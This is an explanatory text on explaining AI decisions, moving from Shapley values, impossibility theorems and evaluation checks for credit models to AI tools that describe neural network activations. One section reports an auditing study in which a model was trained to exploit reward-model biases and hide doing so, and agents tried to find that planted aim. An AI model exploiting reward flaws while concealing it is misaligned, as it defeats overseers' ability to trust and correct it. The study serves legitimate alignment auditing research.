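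Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. A program that applies the formula directly needs the model's average output for every subset of the facts, and n facts have 2ⁿ subsets. That means 4 subsets for our lender's model and 1,048,576 for a model with 20 inputs. With 20 inputs and a comparison group of 100 people, explaining one refusal would take about 105 million runs of the model.

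Shapley values are quicker to calculate for some models. If a model is a weighted sum and its inputs are independent, the value of a fact is its weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. For decision trees, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that if a forest averages its trees, its Shapley values are the average of the trees' Shapley values. A program can therefore take one tree at a time and use its branching structure instead of trying every subset of facts.

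These methods are still getting faster. In older ones, part of the running time grew with the number of applicants multiplied by the size of the comparison group. In newer ones, according to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), it grows with the sum of the two. For a lender with 100,000 refusals and a comparison group of 10,000, that part shrinks from a billion units of work to 110,000. *QuadraSHAP* (May 2026) reported a method for graphics processors that was on average about five times as fast as the one in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026). A lender that uses averaged trees has no practical reason to estimate the values from random subsets.

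For other models, researchers have proved that no such shortcut works in general unless very widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. A problem is NP-hard if we could use a fast method for it to quickly solve a huge family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It is #P-hard if we could use a fast method for it to quickly count the solutions to such puzzles, which computer scientists think is even harder.

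Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when the inputs are independent, calculating Shapley values is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average output. The Shapley values add up to the applicant's score minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the score gives the average. They also showed how to recover the Shapley values by calculating the average under several slightly different populations and solving a set of linear equations.

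Shapley values are easy to calculate for linear regression but very hard (#P-hard) for logistic regression, one of the simplest models that lenders use. The calculation is hard only if the lender explains the model's probabilities. If it explains the log-odds instead, the calculation is easy, because the log-odds are a weighted sum and the shortcut for weighted sums applies.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to more versions of the calculation. For single trees and for forests that average their trees' outputs, a program can calculate interventional values efficiently, but conditional values are NP-hard even when the comparison group is an ordinary set of records. Both versions are hard for several kinds of neural network and for forests whose trees vote on a category. For these voting forests, even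 comparison with a single person is hard.

The proof for voting forests turns a logic puzzle into a forest. The puzzle is to determine whether any combination of yes-or-no facts meets every condition on a list. The researchers build one tree per condition, which votes yes only if its condition is met and one extra fact is also true. Then they add trees that always vote no, one fewer than the number of conditions, so the forest returns yes only if every condition is met. They explain the forest's decision in a case where every fact is true by comparing it with a case where every fact is false, because mixing the two cases produces every possible combination. The extra fact gets a Shapley value above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to calculate that value would also solve the puzzle quickly.

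HART was a forest whose trees voted on each label, so this result applies to its labels. A program could have efficiently calculated how much each fact raised the share of trees voting "high risk", because that share is an average. But a fact can raise the share without changing which label wins, and the suspect's treatment depended on the winning label.

These theorems are about the worst case, and an actual model may be much easier. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) sort the subsets into batches and calculate upper and lower limits on how much a fact can matter within each batch. The program splits a batch only if its limits are too far apart. On their hardware, checking every subset ran out of memory beyond 2²⁰ subsets. Their method found exact values for neural networks with up to 2²⁵ subsets, about 34 million, and useful limits for one with 2⁶⁰. For a network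 trained on German credit data, it took 20 seconds, while checking every subset took 9, so it is worth using only for larger problems. It failed to find tight limits on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs.

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied simplified networks, whose internal numbers are all +1 or −1, to find out what makes exact calculation hard. Exact calculation is efficient if the network's layers are narrow, but it stays hard for wide networks even if they have few layers. This may help someone designing a network to be explained. Most users of large networks will have to use estimates and decide how much error they can tolerate.

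### Can a rule settle the choices?

Software can do all of this arithmetic, but people choose the comparison group, the neighbourhood and the counterfactual to report. They can make these choices once for all applicants. For example, a lender could decide to explain the predicted risk, use interventional values, and compare each refused applicant with everyone it accepted in the previous calendar year. A program could then write 100,000 letters, each stating who was in the comparison group, without staff working on individual cases.

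It would be better for a regulator to write the rule than a lender, because a lender has an interest in choosing the group that makes its refusals hardest to dispute. Nothing prevents a regulator from naming one group for all lenders, but the American commentary gives only examples, and the European judgment on Dun & Bradstreet leaves the choice to companies.

A rule for choosing LIME's neighbourhood is harder to justify, because σ doesn't correspond to anything an applicant cares about. One could require the copy to match the model exactly for the applicant and for every change to a single fact, which gives 50 and 40 for our applicant. But a lender that wants to tell people about these changes can run the model on each one and report the results without using a copy.

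For counterfactuals, the law could require lenders to report every change that would have been enough on its own, leaving out facts that nobody can alter. Our applicant would then learn both ways to get a loan. The rule would fail applicants who need two changes at once, since a large model has too many pairs of inputs to list. Also, no list of alterable facts fits everyone. Most people can raise their income eventually, but someone who has just retired probably can't.

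Applicants could choose the comparison themselves. A lender could offer a form where they enter changes they are considering and see the new prediction, or ask to be compared with a particular person, such as a neighbour. Staff would not have to work on each case, but lenders would object that the form helps applicants game the model and lets rivals copy it by submitting many queries. Limiting the number of tries would reduce both risks. Applicants who don't know what to ask would still depend on the default letter, which uses a comparison group that someone else chose.

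## Checking whether an explanation is true of the model

Suppose a second lender predicts the risk of default by addition. Everyone starts at 10%, a low income adds 35 percentage points, and a short credit history adds 25. Like our lender, it refuses anyone whose risk is 40% or higher.

| Applicant | Our lender's learned model | Decision | Additive rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor short history | 10% | Accept | 10% | Accept |
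| Low income only | 30% | Accept | 45% | Refuse |
| Short history only | 20% | Accept | 35% | Accept |
| Both | 70% | Refuse | 70% | Refuse |

Both lenders predict a 70% risk for our applicant. If they calculate Shapley values by comparing the applicant with someone who has neither problem, both will attribute 35 points of that risk to income and 25 to history. But if the applicant builds up a longer history, our lender will predict a 30% risk and accept them, while the other will predict 45% and refuse them again. Both lenders' attributions are correct, but the applicant can't tell from them whether a longer history would be enough.

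Attributions can also differ when the applicant's options are the same. Suppose our lender's model gave people with neither problem a risk of 20% instead of 10%. The applicant would still score 70%, 30% with a longer history, or 20% with a higher income. But the attributions would fall to 30 and 20, because they depend partly on how the model scores people quite unlike the applicant.

### The impossibility theorems

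The problem extends beyond tiny models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a comparison case to the actual one.

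The theorem is about someone who sees only an attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near one case. For example, a higher income might raise the applicant's score or lower it. Specificity is the chance that the person accepts the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that they reject it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit each description. The theorem states that

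specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a 50% chance of being right either way, so they already reach this limit.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the case and any attribution, then construct a model that has both. They keep the model's behaviour near the case fixed and change it elsewhere until the attribution equals the chosen number. Doing this for two opposite behaviours, with the same attribution each time, produces two models that nobody can tell apart by their attributions. Changing the risk of people with neither problem, as above, is a small example of the same method.

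The theorem applies only if the input varies continuously around the case, the comparison group includes values outside that neighbourhood, and the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any nearby behaviour with straight-line pieces further away. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Our lender's two yes-or-no facts don't vary continuously, so the table illustrates the theorem but isn't an instance of it. If people know that a model is a weighted sum, the theorem doesn't apply, and they can work out the model's behaviour from the attributions.

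Real networks might never resemble the awkward models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They took 20 cases from each dataset, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the network's output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change, or predicted whether the input mattered much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

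Shapley values aren't meant to predict the effect of small changes, and the theorem doesn't suggest that anyone has miscalculated them. But people do use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on their measure of patients' survival. Effects that cancel out can also produce a value near zero.

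### Testing a statement on the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered cases. Their example tests whether a model is sensitive to ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect larger than 1% from changes of up to 5%. The test catches such effects more than 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. For a single input, their formula requires only five runs. The number rises steeply with more inputs because an effect may appear only for certain combinations of changes. Our applicant's question is about one yes-or-no fact, so it takes a single run.

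In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt regards a simple copy of a model, such as the one LIME produces, as a tool for deriving explanatory statements rather than an explanation in itself. On this view, it doesn't matter much which tool suggested the statement "a longer history would have got you the loan". A program can run each model once and establish that the statement is true of our lender and false of the lender that adds.

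This partly answers Babic and Cohen, who argue that after-the-fact explanations are poor guides to action because they are not unique. The two lenders illustrate this problem, but the applicant can rely on a statement that the lender has tested on the model. Babic and Cohen also call these explanations "insincere-by-design", meaning that they don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision. Running the model doesn't fully answer that objection, because it confirms what the model would do but not how it reaches its decision.

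### Why useful advice can't always be stable

Giving similar people similar explanations can conflict with giving them useful advice, although this kind of stability seems reasonable and researchers often treat it as a sign of quality. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that, for some models, no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever someone could get the result they want by a change within their reach, the attribution points towards such a change. It is robust if the attribution never jumps when a person's details change slightly.

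One example came from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Suppose a program accepts a portrait only if the background is at least 2 units darker or 2 units lighter than the face, and the user can change the background by up to 3 units. If the background is 1.5 units darker than the face, only darkening it further will work, because lightening it enough would take 3.5 units. If it is 1.5 units lighter, only lightening it further will work. An explanation that changes smoothly from "darken" to "lighten" between these two cases must at some point recommend no change, even though the program would reject the photograph.

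Because counterfactual explanations give useful advice whenever there is any to give, they sometimes have to jump, giving different advice to very similar applicants. In our earlier example, a program divided each shortfall by its typical spread, which was €1,000 a month for income and four years for credit history, and recommended fixing whichever result was smaller. Suppose two applicants are both two years short of an adequate credit history. If one is also €490 a month short of an adequate income, the program would advise earning more. If the other is €510 short, it would advise building a longer history. Both pieces of advice are true, so a test that penalises jumps would penalise the lender for giving correct advice.

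The conflict disappears for some simple models. If any blend of two acceptable applicants is also acceptable, there is always exactly one nearest acceptable case, and it moves smoothly as the applicant's details change. Fokkema and colleagues expect most useful models to be too complicated for this. They also suggest giving people a set of options instead of one, so that both applicants would receive the same two suggestions.

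### Scrambling the model

An explanation that describes a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected a neural network's output. They replaced the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

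Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Those maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of the network's layers, they could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the method's map, but the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. Someone judging by eye might have trusted the new map even though the network could no longer recognise birds.

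*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes *Sanity Checks*, reporting that the test's result depends on the task and the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp passed. A likely reason is that a map of a single-object picture has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. Our applicant's letter has the same problem. If the lender scrambled the percentages in its table, a letter that cited low income and short history might well stay the same, because the model uses no other facts.

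Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It takes little compute and doesn't require a known correct explanation, but it can only catch explanations that ignore the model. An explanation that was the exact opposite of the truth would pass as long as it changed when the weights did.

### When methods disagree

Another option is to explain the same decision with several methods and see whether they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which facts came top, in what order, and whether each fact counted for or against the person. They were mostly unconcerned about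 the sizes of the numbers the methods gave each fact, which they thought were not comparable. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on real data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 inputs instead of seven, and more still on news articles. But LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions of photographs very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

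In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and chose which to rely on. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- They thought one method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
- They were used to LIME or SHAP for tables (23%).

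Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these, because people who pick the explanation they already expected tend to miss surprising rules, such as the one about asthma and pneumonia.

Krishna and colleagues also asked how people settled disagreements between explanations in their own work. They report that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Half had a personal rule, about a third had no method, and the rest suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

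Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. LIME's narrowest copy and SHAP give our applicant different numbers because they measure different things, and both describe the lender's model correctly.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that an explanation is true either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more, with a setting to control how much. The second lender's additive rule is an extreme case, where LIME gives 35 and 25 at any width, the same as SHAP. Those numbers would still mislead an applicant who used them as a guide to our lender's model. Training for agreement might produce a model that is easier to explain, but it doesn't verify explanations of the lender's original model.

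### Models with known reasons

The most direct test is to apply an explanation method to a model whose correct explanations are already known. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, argue that researchers need such tests because other measures lack an independent standard for judging the explanation. They cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and several studies that found many common measures unreliable.

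In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with one simple kind of behaviour, and ran popular explanation methods on 1,000 cases per network. The table gives the average squared difference between each method's numbers and the known answer, so 0 is perfect.

| Method | Weighted sum | One input changes another's weight | Every condition must be met | One input cancels another |
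|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.179 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.470 |

All four methods could explain a weighted sum, but none was best at everything else. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gaps between them probably come from estimation errors. Even if Shapley values are the right method, a lender could get a worse explanation by choosing a program that estimates them less accurately.

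The benchmark also revealed a mistake in Captum, a popular software library. One network had inputs that made no difference to its output, so they should have received no credit. Captum's version of a method called DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this test, and the error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues followed the calculation recommended by the method's inventors. A lender that used the faulty version could have given credit to irrelevant inputs in every letter.

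### Who decides the right answer?

Even for a model built by hand, the right attribution depends on how importance is defined. When one input changes another's weight, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues first removes the input whose weight changes, so that input gets all the credit for the interaction. Shapley values split this credit between the two inputs, so even exact Shapley values count as wrong on this benchmark. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead define an input's importance as the change in the model's output when only that input changes.

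Here is what each definition gives for our applicant.

| Definition of the right answer | Points for income | Points for history |
|---|---|---|
| Change each fact alone | 50 | 40 |
| Take away low income first, then short history | 50 | 10 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 35 | 25 |

All three correctly describe the lender's four-row table. A benchmark based on the first would favour LIME's narrowest copy, and one based on the last would favour SHAP. Lee and colleagues give no correct attribution for arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not", because they found a comparison case too difficult to define.

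The correct explanation is even harder to establish for a trained model. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) trained networks on invented tables with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome. SHAP's ranking of the inputs correlated with the true ranking at 0.64 when the rule was a weighted sum, and at 0.47 when the inputs interacted. LIME's correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.23. When the inputs interacted, SHAP gave about half of the credit to inputs that didn't affect the outcome, and LIME gave them 63%.

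These results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they look, because Katakam's true ranking comes from the rule that generated the data, not from the network. The networks fitted their training records perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so they may really have used some of the noise. If so, an explanation that gave the noise some importance would be faithful. Katakam reduces the problem by leaving out cases that the network got wrong, but a network can also reach a right answer for a bad reason. He works for the credit company Credit Karma and was testing his own method, which had the highest correlations on all the invented tables.

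For real records of incomes and credit card defaults, Katakam had no known correct ranking of the inputs to compare against. Instead, he took the inputs that each method ranked highest, replaced them with their averages, retrained the network, and measured how much accuracy it lost. The methods scored nearly the same, and his own came last on the income data. This check runs automatically, but it tests a ranking averaged over everyone, so our applicant couldn't use it to find out whether their own letter was right.

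Images raise the same difficulty. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that outlining the bird in a photograph doesn't give the true explanation, because the network may also rely on the background. The researchers therefore put simple shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumed that a network trained to recognise the shapes would rely on them. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with shapes and dinosaurs. When the backgrounds gave no clue to the answer, the explanation methods assigned about 95% of the credit to the object for one type of network, but only about 70% for another. These figures don't show whether the methods were less accurate for the second network or whether it really used the backgrounds more.

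*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one way to be sure what a network computes, which is to write a simple program and convert it directly into the network's weights. The network then does exactly what the program does. But an explanation method that succeeds on small networks built this way may still fail on a large trained one, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge about their own networks.

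### Which checks need a person

Software can run all of these checks once someone has set them up. They differ in what people have to decide.

| Check | What software can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on altered facts | Confirm or refute a statement about what would have changed the decision | Which changes are worth mentioning |
| Explain similar cases | Find explanations that jump | Whether a jump is a mistake |
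| Scramble the weights | Measure how much the explanation changes | How much change is enough, and which cases make a fair test |
| Compare methods | Count how often they name the same facts | Which method answers the reader's question |
| Explain a model with known reasons | Measure the error | What the right answer is |

The check on altered facts matters most to an applicant and requires the least judgement. Our lender has two facts to alter in each refused applicant's file, so for 100,000 refusals a program would run the model 200,000 times. That is quick even for a much larger model. The lender could therefore check the advice in every letter, instead of paying staff for 1,000 hours of work a year to check one letter in a hundred.

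The staff could then spend their time on statements that a program can't check until someone defines them. Calling income the "main reason" for the refusal is true by every definition in the table of right answers above. But if the program removes the short history first, history gets 40 points and income only 20. Someone has to choose a definition, write it down, and make sure applicants understand "main reason" the same way.

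The lender's own staff may not be the best people to check its explanations, because a model's owner can deliberately make them misleading. A regulator who wants to verify the explanations should run the checks on the model that actually makes the decisions.

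## Using AI to describe the inside of a neural network

To learn how a model reaches a decision, and not just what it would decide, someone has to look inside it. Between its input and its output, a neural network computes long lists of numbers called activations, and nobody can tell what they stand for just by looking at them. Researchers used to work this out by hand, a few numbers at a time. Now they also use AI systems to describe what the numbers stand for, hoping to remove most of the human labour. If this worked reliably, it would disprove the last premise of the argument that explaining needs people, which is that software can't yet do the job alone.

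Our lender's four-row table has no internal workings to describe, so suppose another lender uses a language model. The lender gives the model each application, including a covering letter, and the model answers "accept" or "refuse". It answers "refuse" for our applicant too.

### Labelling one neuron at a time

A neuron is one of the simple calculating units in a network, and its activation is a single number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe early researchers who inspected neurons one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In 2023 Bills and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, automated this work. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, in three steps:

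1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and proposes a description, such as "mentions of unpaid debts".
2. A language model that has only the description predicts how active the neuron will be on new passages.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is the description's score.

Nobody has to read the passages, but a high score shows only that the description predicts the neuron's activity. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat the OpenAI team's warning that the score can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely occurs with it. Suppose a neuron in the lender's network responds to youth. If nearly all the young applicants in the test passages have short credit histories, the description "short credit history" will score almost as well as "youth".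 But it will wrongly predict that the neuron responds to a 50-year-old applicant whose credit history is short because she has just moved to the country.

Single neurons are also hard to label because each one helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few components from a large learned dictionary. These components are often easier to interpret, but a person or a model still has to label each one, and Šekrst and Geld consider this the slowest and least reliable stage.

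A better test of a label is to change the network and see how its output changes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a component that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have had this effect. But this kind of analysis takes a lot of human effort for every prompt.

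### From activations to English and back

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a method that does without separate labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Each round of training goes like this:

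1. The original model reads a passage, and a program records its activation at one layer, meaning one stage of the network's calculation.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of that activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into a list of numbers.
4. The program measures the squared difference between the rebuilt list and the original.
5. The training software adjusts the verbaliser to favour descriptions that led to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller.

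The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average of all activations. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the descriptions gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

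The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in English, or even to be about the activation. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. So before the main training, they had Claude summarise many passages while imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and trained both copies on these summaries. That alone brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty for straying from the style of the summaries keeps the text readable. People wrote the instructions for the summaries but did not have to describe any activations.

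### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a message entirely in English. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not trigger the switch. In all five conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model began to write in it.

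The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which nobody would have thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves guessed that this happened because some training examples paired a message translated into English with an untranslated reply. They confirmed the guess by finding such examples in the training data, using a search that didn't depend on the descriptions.

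The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description identified something that affects the rhyme, although the other attempts failed or gave odd results.

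### False details

A lot of what the descriptions say is also made up. In the couplet example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and they advise reading the descriptions for themes. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions at several neighbouring words.

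Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for other companies' open models. They had a language model split each description into claims and check them against the original passage. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

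An unsupported claim may still be true, since a description might correctly report something the model inferred but the passage didn't state. Despite their errors, the descriptions were informative enough that a language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and badly written sentences as the rebuilding improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in theirs. Neither team found that better rebuilding made the descriptions more truthful.

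Other experiments suggest why. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in a released autoencoder's descriptions to a false alternative. Only about 2% of these changes noticeably affected the quality of the rebuilt activation. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true figure is probably higher, but most of the score evidently comes from the gist. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner deliberately started one autoencoder on implausible descriptions. It finished with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version.

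Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts he knew. In all five ordinary runs, the two models developed private codes, with the reconstructor relying on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for private codes in the Claude versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes did little harm to the reconstructions, so private codes are probably not a large part of how those versions work.

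Šekrst and Geld argue that the score itself is the problem, because a text can identify an activation without explaining what it does. For the refused applicant, the verbaliser might write, "The letter mentions a short credit history, and the model is treating this as a sign of carelessness." The reconstructor may need only the first half, so the score may hardly change if the second half is wrong and the model really treats a short history as a sign of youth. The experiment with "mouse" doesn't remove this objection, because the change in the poem, not the score, confirmed the role of that activation.

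Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to correct for this by adding a language model that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final phase of training. Claims that could be compared with the text became substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also applies only to claims about the text, so it would not penalise a false statement about how the model used the applicant's credit history.

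More training doesn't always help either. Results improved on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests during the first 100 rounds, but then declined on some, even though the rebuilding kept getting better. People therefore have to decide when to stop, using some measure other than the rebuilding score.

### Looking for a planted aim

Someone still has to read a verbaliser's output and work out what it means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this job to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and plan its own investigation. The agent examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave.

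The researchers had trained the target model on invented documents about a scientific paper that listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then taught the target to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to discover this underlying aim, not just notice that the target added chocolate to recipes.

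According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the network. The autoencoder improved the success rate, but agents using it still failed in most attempts.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a component related to the planted aim. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the idea of reward models that connected them. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

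Bazzani and Mossing reduce this problem by giving the verbaliser the activations from 28 layers at once. Their version was better at revealing secret words in some specially trained models whose words showed up more clearly in early layers. It still rebuilds only one layer, and they suggest that it may leave out useful information from the other layers if that information doesn't help rebuild that one.

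### Can agents replace the researchers?

Another kind of agent runs experiments on a network's parts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one to explain circuits, small sets of components that together perform a task. One circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". Many of the components are attention heads, which determine the earlier words the network uses at each point.

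The researchers chose six circuits that human experts had already explained, so they could compare the answers. For each component, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and revised them. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. Its explanations often agreed with the experts', but so did those of a much simpler system, in which the same language model received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass.

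The comparison with experts was a poor test, partly because the model had memorized some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for sentences like the one about Anna, without letting it run experiments, it listed the components and their published roles. To find out how much it relied on memory, they mixed random noise into the experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the model wasn't relying on memory alone. At lower levels of noise, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the model remembered the answer or that the pattern was still detectable.

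Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. They had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that gave a different label would have lost marks for what may have been a better answer.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their internal weights should make little difference to the network's output. A program swaps every pair of heads, measures how much the output changes, and calculates whether heads that an AI system grouped together are more alike than heads in different groups. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows the two AI systems' average scores over repeated runs on the five tasks that the researchers measured this way.

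| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Who received the object (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Which object is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems did better than random grouping on every task. On average, the experts' groups scored well above both systems on three of the five tasks, but the agent came close to them on the Pythia task and on coloured objects. Results varied a lot between runs, and each system's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16. The measure covers only the grouping, so a system could put the right heads together, describe their job wrongly and still get a perfect score.

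In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small networks built to carry out known programs, so that it could not rely on remembered answers and the correct answers were not in doubt. The agent identified the general role of a component up to 79% of the time and the task of the whole network up to 83% of the time, depending on which language model it ran on. Its detailed descriptions were worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

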